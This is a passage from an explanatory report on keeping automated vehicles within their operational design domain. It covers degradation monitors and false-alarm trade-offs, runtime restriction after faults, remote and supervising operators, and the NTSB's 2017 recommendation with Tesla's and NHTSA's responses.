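(0.92 × 0.05) / (0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.05) = 0.046 / 0.122 ≈ 38%

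If the detector were degraded only in light rain after dark, which occurs 2.4% of the time, false alarms would make up 68% of the flagged time, even though the monitor would be no worse.

The operator could choose a looser setting that raises fewer false flags but also misses more degraded time.

| | Sensitive setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded time that the monitor flags | 95% | 80% |
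| Good time that it flags by mistake | 5% | 1% |
| Share of flagged time that is false | 38% | 13% |
| Falsely flagged time per sixteen-hour day | 44 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Degraded time without a flag per day | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |

The looser setting restores 35 minutes of service a day, which passengers and accountants will notice. It also quadruples the time without protection. Nobody will notice that increase until the shuttle hits someone, because its logs do not record pedestrians it fails to detect.

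Safety margins add to the pressure to relax the limit. The shuttle slows down at 5.5 lux instead of 5 to allow for measurement error, and engineers might let it speed up again only at 7 lux so that it doesn't keep switching between speeds. The operator then sees the shuttle moving slowly at 6 lux, although the ODD permits full speed. Each margin has a good reason, but someone who sees only the delays may conclude that the limit is too strict.

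This account of operators' incentives is mostly an inference, since neither interview study examined operators. One interviewee did say that a second check was good for safety but "reduces the overall system performance". NHTSA raised the same trade-off when it asked Tesla whether reducing false alarms from its degradation detection led to more misses.

If the shuttle responds to a flag by slowing down instead of stopping, a false flag delays its passengers by a few minutes, and the operator has less reason to loosen the threshold. Stopping also carries risk. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites research showing that the timing of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the choice of stopping strategy affect safety after a fault. Any change to the threshold should also need approval from the owner of the ODD entry, because the change affects how much protection the entry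 gives.

### Restricting the ODD after a fault

When a component degrades, a vehicle may still be able to drive safely, but in fewer conditions. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) addressed this case in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), their vehicle switches to a degraded mode and drives only in a "restricted operational domain", a subset of its ODD suited to what still works.

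In terms of the earlier regions, the vehicle repeats the intersection with each component's current region:

Restricted domain = ODD ∩ R′₁ ∩ R′₂ ∩ … ∩ R′_n

where R′_k is the set of conditions in which component k, in its present state, still meets its requirement. The shuttle might respond to three faults as follows:

| Detected fault | Restricted domain | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The wiper stops working | Dry weather | Finish the trip if it is dry, otherwise stop at the next safe place |
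| The light meter fails | Daylight, by the clock | Return to the depot before sunset |
| The camera turns on its mount | None | Stop as soon as it is safe |

Without this method, the shuttle would have to stop for every fault, even a broken wiper on a sunny day. Colwell built a proof of concept on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. In a related proposal, Koopman and colleagues divide the ODD into smaller parts, so that a vehicle can drive more slowly and carefully in some of them.

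The number of cases grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components that can each be working or failed give 1,024 combinations, too many to test individually. Engineers can calculate a restricted domain for each combination by intersecting the components' separate limits, but the result may be wrong when components interact, so they would have to test at least the most likely combinations.

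Runtime restriction also depends on detecting the fault. A broken wiper motor can trigger an error code, but a film of dirt may not. Drizzle on a working camera is not a fault, so the shuttle would not restrict its operation unless a rain sensor or monitor detected the drizzle.

### Remote operators

A person in a control room can watch the weather radar, compare several shuttles and suspend the service. This works well for conditions that change over minutes, but less well for saving a particular pedestrian. Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 47 km/h, the shuttle travels about 24 metres before it begins to brake and another 21 metres while braking. It needs 45 metres to stop, but in light rain after dark the camera detects pedestrians reliably at only 28 metres.

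The operator also depends on the shuttle's own camera. Drops on the lens hide a pedestrian from a person as well as from a model, although a person may recognise a blurred figure that the model misses. The operator depends on the video link too, and *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) lists connectivity among the usual parameters of an ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives remote driving its own ODD, based, as its title indicates, on whether the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle would need to do this by itself if the connection failed.

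### Supervising drivers

In partially automated (Level 2) cars, the driver has to watch the road and notice when conditions no longer suit the system. A person can recognise drizzle or glare without a special sensor. But the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes humans as poor monitors of automation, because their attention drifts when they have little to do.

In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California. According to the NTSB, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and towards a barrier about six seconds before the impact, and gave no alert. The driver neither braked nor steered, most likely because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

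Carmakers add monitors to keep drivers attentive, but these can also be slow. In the Delray Beach crash, Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed of 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, when the car would have travelled about 770 metres. Ford's newer system tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and warns drivers who look away for five seconds, but the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer.

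### The 2017 recommendation on design conditions

The NTSB has tried to make carmakers responsible for enforcement. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, on a road with cross traffic. The following September, the board adopted its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), and asked six carmakers to add safeguards limiting automated control systems "to those conditions for which they were designed". According to KQED, the board's chairman said that satellite positioning and maps should make this possible.

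By January 2020, the board had rated the responses of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo as acceptable. Tesla had not officially responded. During another investigation, Tesla told the board that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use such a system. Tesla cited J3016, which makes the driver responsible for supervision at Level 2 but also assigns a limited ODD to Level 2 features, so Tesla's reading is hard to defend.

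The Delray Beach crash happened while the recommendation was still open. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was for limited-access roads, but the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings. The road where the crash happened had 34 junctions and private driveways within five miles. NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system and the lack of a federal method for checking such restrictions as contributing causes. In October 2021, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla that it was still the only one of the six companies that had not officially responded (quoted in IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*). The board could do little more because it has no power to regulate (PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

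The board had also asked NHTSA, which does regulate carmakers, to develop a way to verify the safeguards. In its reply, NHTSA (2020) called this "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and asked the board to close the recommendation. It argued that design conditions involve many factors, including weather and lighting, that systems differ widely, and that software updates can change a system after sale. It also relied on drivers to remain fully attentive.

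NHTSA's argument is stronger for weather than for roads. Checking whether a system switches on outside its mapped roads is fairly simple, and a regulator could have started there. Checking whether it detects every kind of drizzle that impairs its camera would take far more tests. NHTSA's reliance on the driver is the weaker part of its reply, because the board's investigations had repeatedly found inattentive drivers.

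After the Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. A vehicle can keep to a fixed speed limit without detecting the weather, which is an advantage over the other methods. If the shuttle never exceeded 45 km/h, it would already be below its ceiling when light rain began after dark, even if no sensor detected the rain. This would add 24 seconds to every 3 km of wide street. In faint light, 45 km/h would be too fast because the limit is 35 km/h, so the shuttle would still need a working light meter.
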